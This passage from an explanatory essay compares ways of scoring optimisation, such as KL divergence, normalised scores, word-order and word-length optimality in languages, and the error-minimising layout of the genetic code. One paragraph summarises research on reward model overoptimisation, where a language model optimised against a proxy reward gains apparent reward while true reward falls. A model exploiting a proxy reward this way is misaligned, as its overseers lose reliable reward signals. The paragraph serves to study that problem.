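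The equivalence is correct, but its bits are just renamed units of utility. If the utilities are multiplied by ten, a late parcel saves 30 bits over a lost one instead of 3. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems might supply the missing scale, because when a system picks better options more often without always picking the best, its choices show how large a difference has to be before it matters. Such a scale would make the unit of utility meaningful, which Gietelink Oldenziel's and MacDermott's conditions do not allow. Another participant asked how anyone would find the scale.

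Wentworth's descriptions are also easy to confuse with the narrowing of possibilities that the rank-based score measures. A commenter on his post imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and a person who hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest. Guaranteeing a state that the person likes narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, however much the person hates the others.

### The smallest change that would do as well

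Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five formal conditions. It starts from a way of measuring how much an action disturbs the world, whether for better or worse. *Optimisation Measures* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, for this purpose. The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

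For each outcome x, we take the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio of p to q, then average the results, weighted by p. This gives the average evidence, in bits, that one observation would provide for p over q if p were true. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a parcel arrives on time with probability 0.5 by default, and an action raises this to 0.9. A late parcel is five times as probable by default as with the action, so it is 2.32 bits of evidence for the default. An on-time parcel is 1.8 times as probable with the action, so it is 0.85 bits of evidence against the default. Each outcome happens half the time by default, so the average evidence for the default is (2.32 − 0.85) / 2 = 0.74 bits.

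Garrabrant's score is the smallest KL divergence that could have achieved at least the same expected utility:

OP(p, q, u) = the minimum of D(p‖q′) over all q′ with E_q′(u) ≥ E_q(u)

With only two outcomes, the smallest change that does as well as a 0.9 success rate is the change to 0.9 itself, so the action scores the full 0.74 bits. With more outcomes, taking the minimum gives no credit for changes that achieved nothing. If an action also rearranges the clouds, which the customer doesn't care about, the rearrangement adds to the disturbance but not to the score.

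When expected utility falls, the score is negative. Its magnitude is the size of the smallest change to the new distribution that would restore expected utility to the default level.

The measure now correctly ranks the cautious driver above the reckless one. The cautious driver's expected utility is 3. The distribution closest to the default with the same expected utility loses a sixth of the parcels, delivers a third late and delivers half on time. It is 0.14 bits from the default, which is the cautious driver's score. The reckless driver does worse than the default, but a small shift, from losing half the parcels to losing five in twelve, would restore the default's expected utility, so the score is −0.02 bits.

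Garrabrant's measure is not convex-linear, which means that the score for a random mix of actions can differ from the average of their separate scores. Suppose a dispatcher tosses a coin to decide whether to take the action that raises the on-time rate from 0.5 to 0.9 or to do nothing. The overall rate is 0.7, for which the measure gives 0.13 bits, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.37 bits. The measure therefore resembles an entropy that is not an average of information contents. It can score a policy for sending parcels, but that score is not an average of scores for the individual parcels.

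It also gives near-certainty a high score. Raising the on-time rate from 0.5 to 0.99 scores 2.33 bits, raising it to 0.999 scores 3.98, and making punctuality certain scores infinitely many, because a single late parcel would refute a distribution that made lateness impossible. If we swap the two distributions and compute D(q‖p), certainty scores 1 bit, the same as the rank-based score, and a rate of 0.9 scores 0.53 bits. The order of the distributions therefore matters, and the six conditions give little guidance on which order to choose.

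Machine-learning researchers use KL divergence in this swapped order, from a new model to the one it started from, to gauge how hard they have optimised a language model for reward. The reward usually comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a larger reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As the language model was optimised against an imitation, the KL divergence grew, and the reward according to the larger model first rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than the simpler method of generating many answers and keeping the best. The paper advises against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because some changes to a model increase it without affecting reward, while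 small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour a great deal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that model, a KL divergence of K allows an average gain of at most σ√(2K), with K in natural-logarithm units (1.44 bits each). The number of human comparisons used to train the reward model also limits the gain, and more KL divergence cannot raise that limit. Eight units would allow a gain of up to four standard deviations, but all eight could also come from changes of wording that nobody values. Garrabrant's minimum would not count those changes, but computing it requires the true utilities, which the reward model only estimates.

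## Scores that place an outcome between chance and the best

Expected utility needs a unit before it can serve as a score. One useful unit is the difference in utility between a baseline and the best outcome, because the score then gives the share of the possible gain that a process achieved. Two simpler comparisons use the best outcome without a baseline.

The optimality gap is the difference between the actual outcome and the best one. The courier took 32 minutes and the fastest route takes 30, so the gap is 2 minutes. The ratio to the optimum is the best cost divided by the actual cost, which is 30/32, or 0.94. The normalised score adds a baseline. For a cost such as travel time, it is

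normalised score = (baseline − actual) / (baseline − best)

For something we want more of, such as profit, we reverse both subtractions. A route picked at random from the eight takes 50.25 minutes on average. The courier saved 18.25 of the possible 20.25 minutes against that average, and so scores 0.90. The fastest route scores 1 and the slowest scores −1.96. A courier who picks a route at random for every delivery scores exactly zero on average, but still averages 1.1 bits of optimisation power.

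The score changes with the baseline. If the baseline is the 40 minutes that any sensible driver would have managed, the same trip scores 0.80. If the baseline is a colleague who always drives route A, it already equals the best possible outcome, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

To see how these measures differ from optimisation power, suppose that roadworks change the travel times and the courier again takes the second-fastest route.

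| | Original routes | Routes with roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 30, 32, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 90 | 30, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 90 |
| Courier's time | 32 | 58 |
| Optimisation power | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Optimality gap | 2 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Ratio to the optimum | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Normalised score | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The courier still beats six of the eight routes, but most by only a few minutes, and misses nearly all the available saving. The ratio of 0.52 makes this look like a half-success only because a trip of average length would already have a ratio of 0.50.

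### What changes a score and what does not

Measuring the times in seconds turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 120 but doesn't change the ratio or the normalised score. Counting the ten minutes it takes to load the van adds ten minutes to all the times. The gap and the normalised score stay the same, but the ratio rises from 0.94 to 0.95. In general, if we replace every value x with ax + b, where a is positive, b cancels out and the top and bottom of the normalised score are both multiplied by a, so the score doesn't change.

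The normalised score therefore does not depend on the zero or unit of the utility function. It is one of the measures that Proposition 1 allows, with the distance from the baseline to the best outcome as its unit, as long as the best outcome is better than the default. Adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero default probability does not change the score, but adding an imaginary outcome better than all the others does. For example, if someone adds a one-minute flight that no courier can take, the courier's score on the original routes falls from 0.90 to 0.37.

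Ferrer-i-Cancho (2026), in *How to measure the optimality of word or gesture order*, points out that statisticians use a formula of the same form to correct for chance agreement when they compare two ways of grouping items, and biologists have applied it to the genetic code. Researchers have also used it to study human languages, where they can calculate both the baseline and the optimum.

### Keeping related words close together

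Linguists often describe a sentence as a network in which each word except one depends on another word, its head. The distance of a link is the difference between the two words' positions. If "painting" comes three places after "gave" and depends on it, the distance is three. Long links take more effort to process because a listener has to keep track of a link until its second word arrives (Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2022, *The distribution of syntactic dependency distances*).

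Ferrer-i-Cancho, Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *The optimality of syntactic dependency distances*, add up the distances between linked words in each sentence and compare the total with the totals for other orders of the same words. One example sentence has seven words and a total distance of 10. Shuffling n words at random gives an average total of (n² − 1)/3, whichever words are linked, so the average for this sentence is 16. The smallest possible total is 8, though the order that achieves it is ungrammatical.

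They compare four scores. Gamma (Γ) is the actual total divided by the minimum, or 1.25 in the example. Delta (Δ) is the optimality gap, which is 2. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the total lies from the random average. Omega (Ω), which they introduced for this purpose, is the normalised score:

Ω = (16 − 10) / (16 − 8) = 3/4

Some linguists instead count the words between two linked words, so adjacent words are at distance zero. The three totals in the example then become 4, 10 and 2. Gamma rises from 1.25 to 2 even though the word order is the same, while Omega stays at 3/4.

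Gamma and Delta have no random baseline, so they are misleading when sentences differ in length. For example, if the links in each of two sentences form a chain, the minimum total for each sentence is one less than its number of words.

| | 8 words | 29 words |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum total | 7 | 28 |
| Random average | 21 | 280 |
| Actual total | 14 | 84 |
| Gamma | 2 | 3 |
| Delta | 7 | 56 |
| Omega | 0.50 | 0.78 |

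Gamma and Delta are both worse for the longer sentence. But shuffling the words would give an average Gamma of 10 for the longer sentence and 3 for the shorter one, so the longer sentence's actual order is a greater improvement on chance. An early study of Romanian found that Gamma tended to rise with sentence length and took this as a sign of weaker pressure for short links in long sentences. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues consider that interpretation misleading.

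The z-score has the opposite problem, because it has a random baseline but no optimum. Suppose the links in one four-word sentence form a chain, while in another, one word heads the other three. If both have the best possible order, the first gets a z-score of −2 and the second only −1, so the second looks half as well arranged even though no other order would improve it.

### How close languages come

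Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues calculated Omega for sentences from 93 languages in 19 families and averaged the scores for each language. The sentences came from collections in which linguists had marked the links between words. In the largest collection, half of the languages scored 0.70 or more. When the researchers shuffled the words of every sentence, the averages clustered around zero, as expected. Most of the sentences came from written texts, and the texts differed from one language to another.

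To make the comparison fairer, they also used a collection with the same content in 20 languages. Scores there ran from 0.64 for Turkish to 0.88 for Thai. French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese scored higher than English but ranked below it by total distance. Finnish ranked best by that measure and Japanese worst, which probably has more to do with the number of words than with their order. Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2022), in *The optimality of word lengths*, counted 12,691 words in the Finnish version of that collection, the fewest of any language in it, and 24,737 in the Japanese, the most.

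Omega still depends on the annotation convention. English scores 0.70 if annotators treat content words, such as nouns and main verbs, as heads, and 0.80 if they treat prepositions and auxiliary verbs as heads. The score for the Australian language Warlpiri changes from −0.22, which is worse than chance, to 0.42, which is better. A preference for short links influenced the rules of the second convention, so its higher scores are weaker evidence about the languages themselves.

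Longer sentences tended to score higher in 88 of the 92 languages in the largest collection. Three-word sentences scored significantly worse than chance in 12 of 87 languages, including English, German and Japanese. Four-word sentences did so in 3 of 91, and the effect disappeared in longer sentences.

A three-word sentence always has one word with links to both of the others. Omega is 1 if that word is in the middle and −0.5 if it is at either end. A random order puts it in the middle one time in three, so the average is zero. A language's average for three-word sentences is therefore below zero if that word is at an end in more than two thirds of them. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues suggest that this happens because another objective, predictability, outweighs keeping links short. Putting a head last makes it easier to predict, and putting it first makes the words that depend on it easier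 to predict. Both positions lengthen the links, but only slightly in a short sentence.

A follow-up, *Ease of dependency distance minimization in star-like structures* (2026), looks at sentences in which one word heads all or nearly all of the others. When it heads all of them, each step towards the middle reduces the total distance, so the best position is easy to find. But the best order is only modestly better than a random one. With 20 words, its total is 100, while random orders average 133. If the words are linked in a chain instead, the best total is 19. The normalised score does not reflect this difference, since both best orders score 1.

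### Giving the shortest forms to the commonest words

More frequent words tend to be shorter, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. Petrini and colleagues measured how strongly languages follow this pattern by comparing the average word length in a text, counting every occurrence of a word, with a random baseline and an optimum. The baseline is the expected average if the existing lengths were assigned to the existing words at random, which equals the average over the vocabulary with each word counted once. The optimum is the average if the most frequent word had the shortest length, the next most frequent had the next shortest, and so on.

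In their Mandarin sample, the average word is 1.67 characters long, the baseline is 2.18 and the optimum is 1.47. The normalised score is 0.51/0.71, or 0.72. The ratio to the optimum is 0.88, but a random assignment of lengths would already have a ratio of 0.67.

The normalised score averaged 67 per cent across texts with the same content in 20 languages and 8 scripts, with word length measured in characters. A second collection, with recordings and transcripts in 46 languages, gave 62 per cent for length in characters and about 65 per cent for the time speakers took to say each word. Most languages scored somewhat higher in speech than in writing. The exceptions were mainly languages with small samples, such as Panjabi, which had only 98 words of text.

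Scores for individual languages varied widely around these averages. In the texts with the same content, Indonesian scored 41 per cent and Japanese 78 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the writing systems and from decisions about word boundaries. Japanese has many common single-character particles, while Indonesian lengthens words with prefixes and suffixes.

Converting lengths by a constant factor, as from seconds to minutes, leaves the normalised score unchanged, but other changes in how we measure length can alter it. The number of strokes in a Chinese character ranges from one to several dozen, and measuring Chinese words in strokes lowered their score from 72 to 60 per cent. Removing the vowels from languages written in the Latin alphabet also changes short and long words unequally, but it barely affected the normalised scores, while the ratios changed considerably more.

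Petrini and colleagues also tried a score based only on ranks. They used a rank correlation to measure how consistently more frequent words were shorter, then divided it by the strongest correlation possible with the same frequencies and lengths. This score is also 0 for a random assignment and 1 for the best one, but it averaged only 29 per cent on texts where the normalised score averaged 67 per cent. It doesn't account for how many characters a misplaced word adds, and it kept falling as the samples grew. Petrini and colleagues preferred the normalised score partly because it was more stable and showed no significant association with the size of the text, the vocabulary or the alphabet. The two-thirds figure therefore applies to average length, and a different objective would give a different figure for the same words.

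### How the assumed optimum changes the result

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Christian Bentz had earlier described languages as only 30 or 40 per cent optimal. They used the ratio to the optimum and allowed new words to replace the existing ones, under two alternative rules for which vocabularies were possible.

The looser rule, called non-singular coding, requires only that different words have different spellings. With an alphabet of 26 letters, the 26 most common words could have one letter each and the next 676 could have two. The average length would be very short, and real languages scored as 30 per cent optimal. The stricter rule, unique decodability, requires that a reader can split a text into words in only one way, even without spaces. If "a", "b" and "ab" were all words, "ab" would be ambiguous, so this rule excludes many vocabularies of short words. The shortest possible average length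 is therefore greater, and the same languages scored as 40 per cent optimal.

With existing lengths merely reassigned, as in the study by Petrini and colleagues, the same ratio averages 81 per cent in one collection and 73 per cent in the other. The samples differ from the earlier ones, but the main change is in what the optimum allows. The Mandarin figures show the effect on a single sample:

| Assumed optimum | Best average length | Ratio to the optimum | Normalised score |
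|---|---|---|---|
| Words may have no characters at all | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Every word may have one character | 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Existing lengths, reassigned to words | 1.47 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The first optimum is absurd because people who use no characters communicate nothing. The third may still be unrealistic, since a community cannot easily swap the meanings of thousands of words. Petrini and colleagues mention a study in which the gap disappeared once the optimum had to follow each language's own patterns for building and spelling words. A normalised score makes the result easier to interpret once we have chosen an optimum, but it does not protect against choosing a bad one.

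The two coding rules may differ less than the figures of 30 and 40 per cent suggest. According to *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (2025), if word frequencies follow Zipf's rank-frequency law, in which frequency falls as a power of a word's rank, then the best lengths under one rule are a linear function of the best lengths under the other. Both rules then assign longer forms to rarer words in much the same pattern, but the lengths themselves differ.

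### Why random typing is a poor baseline

In 1957 the psychologist George Miller proposed comparing human language with the text a monkey would produce by hitting keys at random, where a word is whatever appears between two spaces. This text might seem an ideal baseline, because the monkey isn't trying to be efficient.

Suppose the keyboard has 26 letters, and after each letter the monkey types another letter with probability 0.8 and a space with probability 0.2. Any particular one-letter word then has a probability of 0.2/26, or 1 in 130. Each additional letter multiplies the probability by 0.8/26, so a particular two-letter word has a probability of 1 in 4,225. Any shorter word is therefore more probable than any longer one.

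The monkey's vocabulary therefore obeys the law of abbreviation perfectly. With these probabilities, no reassignment of lengths could make the average word shorter, so random typing has a normalised score of 1. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Caio Seguin proved that random typing is optimal coding in this sense. Using it as the baseline would compare languages with an optimum rather than with chance. Petrini and colleagues add that people do not produce words by choosing letters at random. Shuffling the existing lengths avoids both problems, because it breaks the connection between length and frequency and leaves everything else unchanged.

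### Matching the baseline to the optimum

*Zipf's Law of Abbreviation in a Logographic Script* (Ergen, 2026) applied the same score to individual Chinese characters, with the number of strokes as the quantity to minimise. In a collection of 259 million characters of modern writing, the average character takes 7.22 strokes. Randomly reassigning the stroke counts would give 12.71, and the best reassignment 4.49, so the score is 0.67. The score for a collection of social media posts was 0.61.

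Because Chinese has only five basic types of stroke, Ergen could also calculate the best uniquely decodable code that uses five symbols. It needs 4.34 strokes per character, only slightly fewer than the best reassignment. Putting that figure into the formula lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.66, so the choice between these two optima hardly matters here. (Real characters do not obey unique decodability anyway. The characters for "person", "enter" and "eight" have the same two strokes in the same order, and readers tell them apart by their arrangement.)

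Ergen suggests that there is a general limit to how far people can compress a usable language, because characters and words both score about two thirds. His own robustness check makes this doubtful. The score is only 0.38 for the 1,000 most common characters and 0.56 for the 6,000 most common, compared with 0.67 for all 11,991. The rarest 3,991 characters make up less than 0.01 per cent of the text but average 15.5 strokes, so including them raises the random baseline a lot but barely changes the actual average. Adding a ten-hour detour as a ninth equally likely route would raise the courier's score in the same way, from 0.90 to 0.98 for the same 32-minute trip. Ergen accepts that scores are comparable only between studies that include similarly rare items, and that this limits his comparison with word lengths.

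The score is more informative when both sides of the comparison use the same characters. Ergen replaced the simplified characters introduced in the mid-twentieth century with their traditional forms and kept modern frequencies fixed. The average rose from 7.22 to 8.80 strokes, and the score fell from 0.67 to 0.56. On this measure, the reform made writing more efficient, but the traditional forms already had most of that efficiency.

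The baseline and the optimum must also allow the same changes. Ferrer-i-Cancho shows this with experiments in which people described events using gestures. The subject, object and verb in a gesture can come in six orders, and the distance between two orders is the number of swaps of neighbouring elements needed to turn one into the other. If people stick to similar orders, the average distance between two gestures is small.

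For one group of Tagalog speakers, the average distance was 0.73. Shuffling the observed frequencies among the six orders gives 0.90 on average and 0.70 at best, for a score of 0.86. If everyone had always used the same order, the distance would have been zero. Taking zero as the optimum while keeping the shuffled baseline would lower the score to about 0.19, but no shuffle can produce zero when people have used several orders. Ferrer-i-Cancho rejects this combination as inconsistent. Zero can consistently be the optimum if the speakers are instead compared with people who choose each order by rolling a die, since they could roll the same number every time. The score is then about 0.51, and it depends partly on how strongly the speakers favour a few orders. The shuffled version holds the frequencies fixed and measures only whether the favoured orders are close together.

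The shuffled version is undefined when people use a single order or use all six equally often, because rearranging the frequencies then changes nothing. It was defined for all eight groups in the data, which covered two kinds of event and speakers of English, Russian, Irish and Tagalog. Every group scored at least 0.77, and four scored 1. A perfect score is not very rare by chance, because there are so few orders to rearrange. One shuffle in 30 would be perfect for a group that used four orders with different frequencies, and one in ten for a group that used three. The probability of four or more perfect scores in eight groups by chance is still only about 3 in 10,000.

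## When rarity and distance from the best disagree: the genetic code and a worm's nervous system

Judging the courier's trip during the roadworks by rarity led to a different verdict than judging it by distance from the best. Biologists disagree in a similar way about the genetic code, which some describe as one in a million and others as far from optimal. Neuroscientists disagree just as widely about the layout of a worm's nervous system.

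### What the genetic code maps

A gene specifies a chain of amino acids, which folds into a protein. Cells read it in triplets of letters from a four-letter alphabet (U, C, A and G). Each triplet, or codon, stands for one amino acid or for "stop", and the genetic code is the table that lists what each codon stands for. Nearly all organisms use the same table. It has 64 codons but only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have a block of several codons.

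Cells sometimes miscopy a letter of a gene or misread a codon while building a protein, and the layout of the table affects how much harm this does. UUU and UUC both stand for phenylalanine, so confusing them doesn't change the protein. Misreading UUU as UUA inserts leucine, which is chemically similar to phenylalanine, so it is likely to do less harm than misreading UUU as UCU, which inserts the less similar serine. *Evolution of the genetic code* (Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin, 2007) reports that 69 per cent of changes to the third letter of a codon leave the amino acid the same, compared with 4 per cent for the first letter and none for the second.

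Most studies measure the harm by polar requirement, which reflects how an amino acid interacts with water. *Interplay of Fidelity and Diversity in the Evolution of the Genetic Code* (Seo, Tlusty and Jo, 2025) lists values of 4.5 for phenylalanine, 4.4 for leucine and 7.5 for serine. The squared difference is therefore 0.01 if UUU becomes UUA and 9 if it becomes UCU. Averaging the squared differences over all single-letter changes, except those to or from "stop", gives the whole table an error score, which is lower when a typical error does less harm.

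### One in a million

In 1991 David Haig and Laurence Hurst compared the real genetic code with 10,000 alternatives. They made each alternative by shuffling the 20 amino acids among the existing blocks of codons, leaving "stop" where it was. Only two alternatives had a lower error cost, which gives the real code about 12 bits of optimisation power. In *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (1998), Freeland and Hurst repeated the test with a million alternatives and found 114 better ones, which gives about 13 bits.

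They then allowed for some errors being more common than others. Experiments suggested that cells misread the third letter of a codon most often and the second least often, and that they tend to confuse letters with similar shapes (U with C, and A with G). Freeland and Hurst weighted the errors accordingly, so that mistaking the second letter for a dissimilar one counted a tenth as much as any mistake in the third. Only one of a million shuffled codes then beat the real one, a rarity of about 20 bits. That code scored 2.61, against 2.63 for the real one, where lower is better.

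The 20 bits are less certain than the 13, partly because the estimate rests on only one random code that beat the real one. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 25 bits. Novozhilov and colleagues used the same weights but also kept the number of codons for each amino acid fixed. About four in a million of their random codes beat the real one, which is equivalent to 18 bits. The weights are uncertain too. Freeland and Hurst warn that the data on misreading are limited, and David Ardell, reviewing the paper by Novozhilov and colleagues, objected that the most usable experiments covered little more than the codon UUU.

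There are 20! ways to shuffle 20 amino acids, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Even if the one-in-a-million figure is right, about 2.4 trillion of these codes would limit the damage from errors better than the one that organisms use.

### How far the real code is from the best one

The biologist Massimo Di Giulio measured how much of the possible reduction in harm from errors the code had achieved. His "percentage distance minimisation" is a normalised score, with the average random code as the baseline and the best code he could find as the optimum. Santos and Monteagudo (2011), in *Simulated evolution applied to study the genetic code optimality*, cite a result of 68 per cent from one of his calculations, and Novozhilov and colleagues cite 62 per cent from another. Critics of the idea that selection shaped the code to limit this harm argue that the percentage would be higher if such selection had been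 the main force.

Santos and Monteagudo searched for better codes with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random codes, favours those with lower error values, swaps pairs of amino acids in them and repeats. Over 50 runs, the best codes had an average error value of 3.51, compared with 5.19 for the real code and 9.41 for the average shuffled code. The real code was therefore 4.22 below the shuffled average, out of a possible 5.90, which gives a score of 0.71. When they weighted the errors as Freeland and Hurst had done, the score rose to 0.84.

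A search algorithm can miss the best code, which would make the real one look better than it is. Buhrman, van der Gulik and colleagues (2009), in *Some mathematical refinements concerning error minimization in the genetic code*, rewrote an earlier search as a quadratic assignment problem, in which the penalty for putting an item in one place depends on which items are in the other places. They could then verify that no shuffle of the amino acids among the existing blocks has a lower penalty than the code the earlier search had found.

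### How both verdicts can be true

Most shuffled codes have an error cost close to the average, and codes become rarer further from it in either direction. If the error costs of all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ codes formed a perfect bell curve, rarity and distance would be related as follows.

| Share of codes at least as good | Optimisation power | Standard deviations better than average | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
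| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 3.1 | 0.35 |
| 1 in a million | 20 bits | 4.8 | 0.54 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 bits | 6.0 | 0.68 |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 bits | 7.0 | 0.79 |
| Only the best code | 61 bits | 8.9 | 1 |

On this curve, a one-in-a-million code is a little over halfway from the average to the best. The first ten bits of rarity cover 35 per cent of the distance, and the next ten cover only 19 per cent. A score of 60 or 70 per cent therefore doesn't count against a claim that a code is extremely rare.

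The real distribution is not a perfect bell curve. With weighted errors, the score of 0.84 implies that the best code is only about 4.4 standard deviations better than average, which is much closer to average than the table implies. This makes the real code look better by distance than by rarity. It is 84 per cent of the way from average to the best code, but it scores only 20 bits for rarity, compared with 61 for the best code. Those 20 bits mean that about one code in a million is as good, which sounds more impressive than 84 per cent but still leaves trillions of better codes.

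Researchers who prefer rarity mainly want to know whether chance could have produced the code, and the best code has no bearing on that. They also argue that better codes are so scarce that evolution was very unlikely to get close to the optimum. Researchers who prefer distance want to know how much room for improvement remained. Santos and Monteagudo add that better codes can be rare among random codes without being hard to find. Their algorithm started with random codes, none of which beat the real code, but after 50 generations most of the population did. By then it had produced about 50,000 codes, whereas Freeland and Hurst tried about a million to find one that beat the real code.

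As with the lock whose switches click, feedback makes a rare outcome easy to reach. But a computer can easily make swaps that may be almost impossible for an organism. Santos and Monteagudo cite Paul Higgs's observation that no known change to the code swapped the amino acids of two blocks. Instead, one amino acid took over a codon from another, usually a neighbour in the table.

Neither scale shows that selection reduced the error cost. The 20 bits are evidence against random shuffling, but there are other possible explanations for the layout. The early code may have had fewer amino acids, with each new one taking over codons from the amino acid that cells made it from. Amino acids related in this way tend to be chemically similar, so the error cost would have been low even without selection for it. Novozhilov and colleagues report that this process alone doesn't explain how low the error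 cost is, but it would make a low error cost less surprising than random shuffling does.

### Changing the alternatives

Both measures depend on the reference set, the alternatives with which the actual outcome is compared. *Optimization of the standard genetic code according to three codon positions* (Błażej, Wnętrzak and colleagues, 2018) uses four reference sets with the same error measure. It places the real code on a scale from 0 per cent for the best code found to 100 per cent for the worst. The last column of the table counts only errors in the second letter.

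| Codes in the reference set | Number of codes | Position of the real code, second letter only |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids swap places only between blocks of the same size | 5.2 × 10⁸ | 80% |
| Amino acids swap places between any blocks | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 41% |
| Each amino acid keeps its number of codons, but they can be anywhere | 5.6 × 10⁶⁴ | 84% |
| Each amino acid has at least one codon | 8.8 × 10⁷⁸ | 28% |

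The real code has the same error cost in every row, but it is closer to the best code in two of the sets and closer to the worst in the other two. When Błażej and colleagues counted errors in all three letters, its position varied much less, from 7 to 16 per cent. On third-letter errors alone, the real code was within 2 per cent of the best code in the two sets that keep the blocks.

Błażej and colleagues prefer a scale that runs from the best code to the worst, rather than to the average random code, because a random sample may not represent all possible codes. For example, one common way of generating random codes gives most amino acids a similar number of codons. But measuring against the worst code makes almost any code look good. In the largest set, the average random code is only about 30 per cent of the way from the best code to the worst, and the real code is 9 per cent of the way,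 which sounds close to perfect. With the average random code as the baseline, the real code's normalised score is roughly (30 − 9)/30, or 0.7, which is about what Di Giulio found.

The choice of reference set also affects rarity. Buhrman and colleagues consider it "strongly misleading" to compare the code only with shuffles that keep its blocks. They used the rules for how cells read the third letter to define a larger set of about 5.9 × 10⁴⁵ workable codes. With a modified error measure, the real code stood out more as the reference set grew. This is probably because the blocks themselves protect against third-letter errors, and a comparison in which every code has the same blocks leaves out that advantage. Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023), in *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*, also criticise earlier studies for sampling only a small part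 of the possible codes.

Novozhilov and colleagues defend the smaller set. The machinery that reads codons checks the first two letters more strictly than the third, so they think blocks like the present ones existed from very early on. If they are right, the blocks are part of the conditions under which the code evolved, and crediting them to selection would exaggerate its effect.

As with the rare Chinese characters, a larger set can also raise a normalised score by making the baseline worse. Santos and Monteagudo repeated their search with codes in which single codons could change their meaning, as in the changes that Higgs describes. With weighted errors, this search found better codes than before, which on its own would lower the real code's score. The score still rose from 0.84 to 0.89, so the average random code in the new set must have been worse by enough to outweigh the improvement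 in the best code.

### Counting more than one property

The one-in-a-million figure also depends on using polar requirement as the objective. Haig and Hurst tested four properties of amino acids, and later studies adopted polar requirement because it gave the strongest evidence that the code keeps the effects of errors small. Choosing the most favourable of four measures makes the result look somewhat rarer than it is.

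*Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability* considers several chemical properties at once and measures the share of mutations that leave them unchanged. This share is 38.5 per cent for the real code. Among 100,000 shuffled codes it ranges from 25.7 to 46.2 per cent, with a median of 33.6, and 5.48 per cent of the codes do at least as well as the real one. The real code therefore scores only about 4 bits, although the shuffling method is the same as in the studies that gave 13 and 20. With the median as the baseline, its normalised score is at most about 0.39, and probably lower, because the best possible code is probably better than the best of these 100,000.

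Wnętrzak, Błażej and colleagues (2018), in *The optimality of the standard genetic code*, separately assessed eight amino acid properties chosen to represent more than 500 published measures. They searched for codes in which errors change all eight properties only slightly. Of the 14,000 codes the search produced with the codon blocks intact, only 25 beat the real code on every property. When they allowed any arrangement of codons, only one did.

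Adding objectives makes any code harder to beat, so this does not show that the real code is almost unbeatable. If the eight properties were unrelated and a random code had an even chance of beating a mediocre one on each, it would have only a 1 in 256 chance of beating it on all eight. Most of the codes that Wnętrzak and colleagues found with the blocks intact were better than the real one on two to five properties and worse on the rest, so they do not count as better overall. The real code is still not Pareto optimal, because 25 codes are better on all eight properties, and Wnętrzak and colleagues conclude that it is only partly optimised.

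### Halfway up a moderate peak

Novozhilov and colleagues asked how much small changes could improve the real code, rather than how it compares with the best of all codes. They treated codes as points in a landscape, where a code is higher if errors do less harm under it. A local peak is a code that no single small change improves, even if better codes exist further away.

Novozhilov and colleagues define a small change as a swap between two groups of four codons or two groups of two. Their algorithm tries all the swaps of one kind, makes the one that lowers the cost most, and repeats until no swap of either kind helps. Starting from the real code, it reached a local peak in 9 swaps. Starting from 300 random codes, it took an average of 19 swaps to reach a peak, and about 8 were enough to match the real code's cost. They therefore describe the real code as about halfway up its local peak.

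"Halfway" refers to the number of swaps. Measured by error cost, the real code is already 91 per cent of the way from the average random code to its own peak. The two figures differ because the algorithm always makes the most useful swap first, so later swaps gain little. The first 8 swaps lower a typical random code's cost from 6.9 to about 2.7, and the next 11 lower it only to about 2.2. If harm is measured instead by how much a change of amino acid affects a protein's stability, the 91 per cent becomes 80.

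Half of the random codes climbed to a higher peak than the real code did, and 81 per cent ended up better than the real code is now. Novozhilov and colleagues also started the algorithm from 100 random codes that were already better than the real one, and all of these reached higher peaks. The landscape is rugged, meaning it has many separate peaks of different heights, so where a climb ends depends heavily on where it starts. A process that only makes improvements can therefore stop far from the best code.

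Ardell objected in his review that swaps of this kind would have been practically impossible once cells could build proteins from all 20 amino acids, because a swap changes every protein at once. He added that the measure of cost creates some of the ruggedness, since it gives many different codes exactly the same cost. Novozhilov and colleagues "plead guilty" to using an unrealistic model, but think it still shows how the real code compares with the alternatives. They also suggest that the code stopped short of its peak because such changes are harmful.

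In 2025, Seo and colleagues concluded instead that the real code is at or near a local peak. They define a small change as giving one codon a new amino acid, which allows 1,159 changes to the real code. Whether any of these lowers the error cost depends on how much weight goes to third-letter errors that confuse similar letters (U with C, or A with G). If the cost uses plain differences in polar requirement, the real code is a local peak once these errors count at least 4.2 times as much as other third-letter errors. If it uses squared differences, as most earlier studies do, the threshold is 214. From mutation rates in fruit flies and humans, they estimate realistic weights of about 5 and 11, which make the code a local peak with plain differences but not with squared ones.

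They also add a second objective, which penalises a code if its share of codons for each amino acid differs from how often that amino acid occurs in proteins. Without it, the best code would use every codon for the same amino acid, since no error could then change the amino acid. With a certain balance between the two objectives, searches from random starting points ended at codes that scored close to the real one on both.

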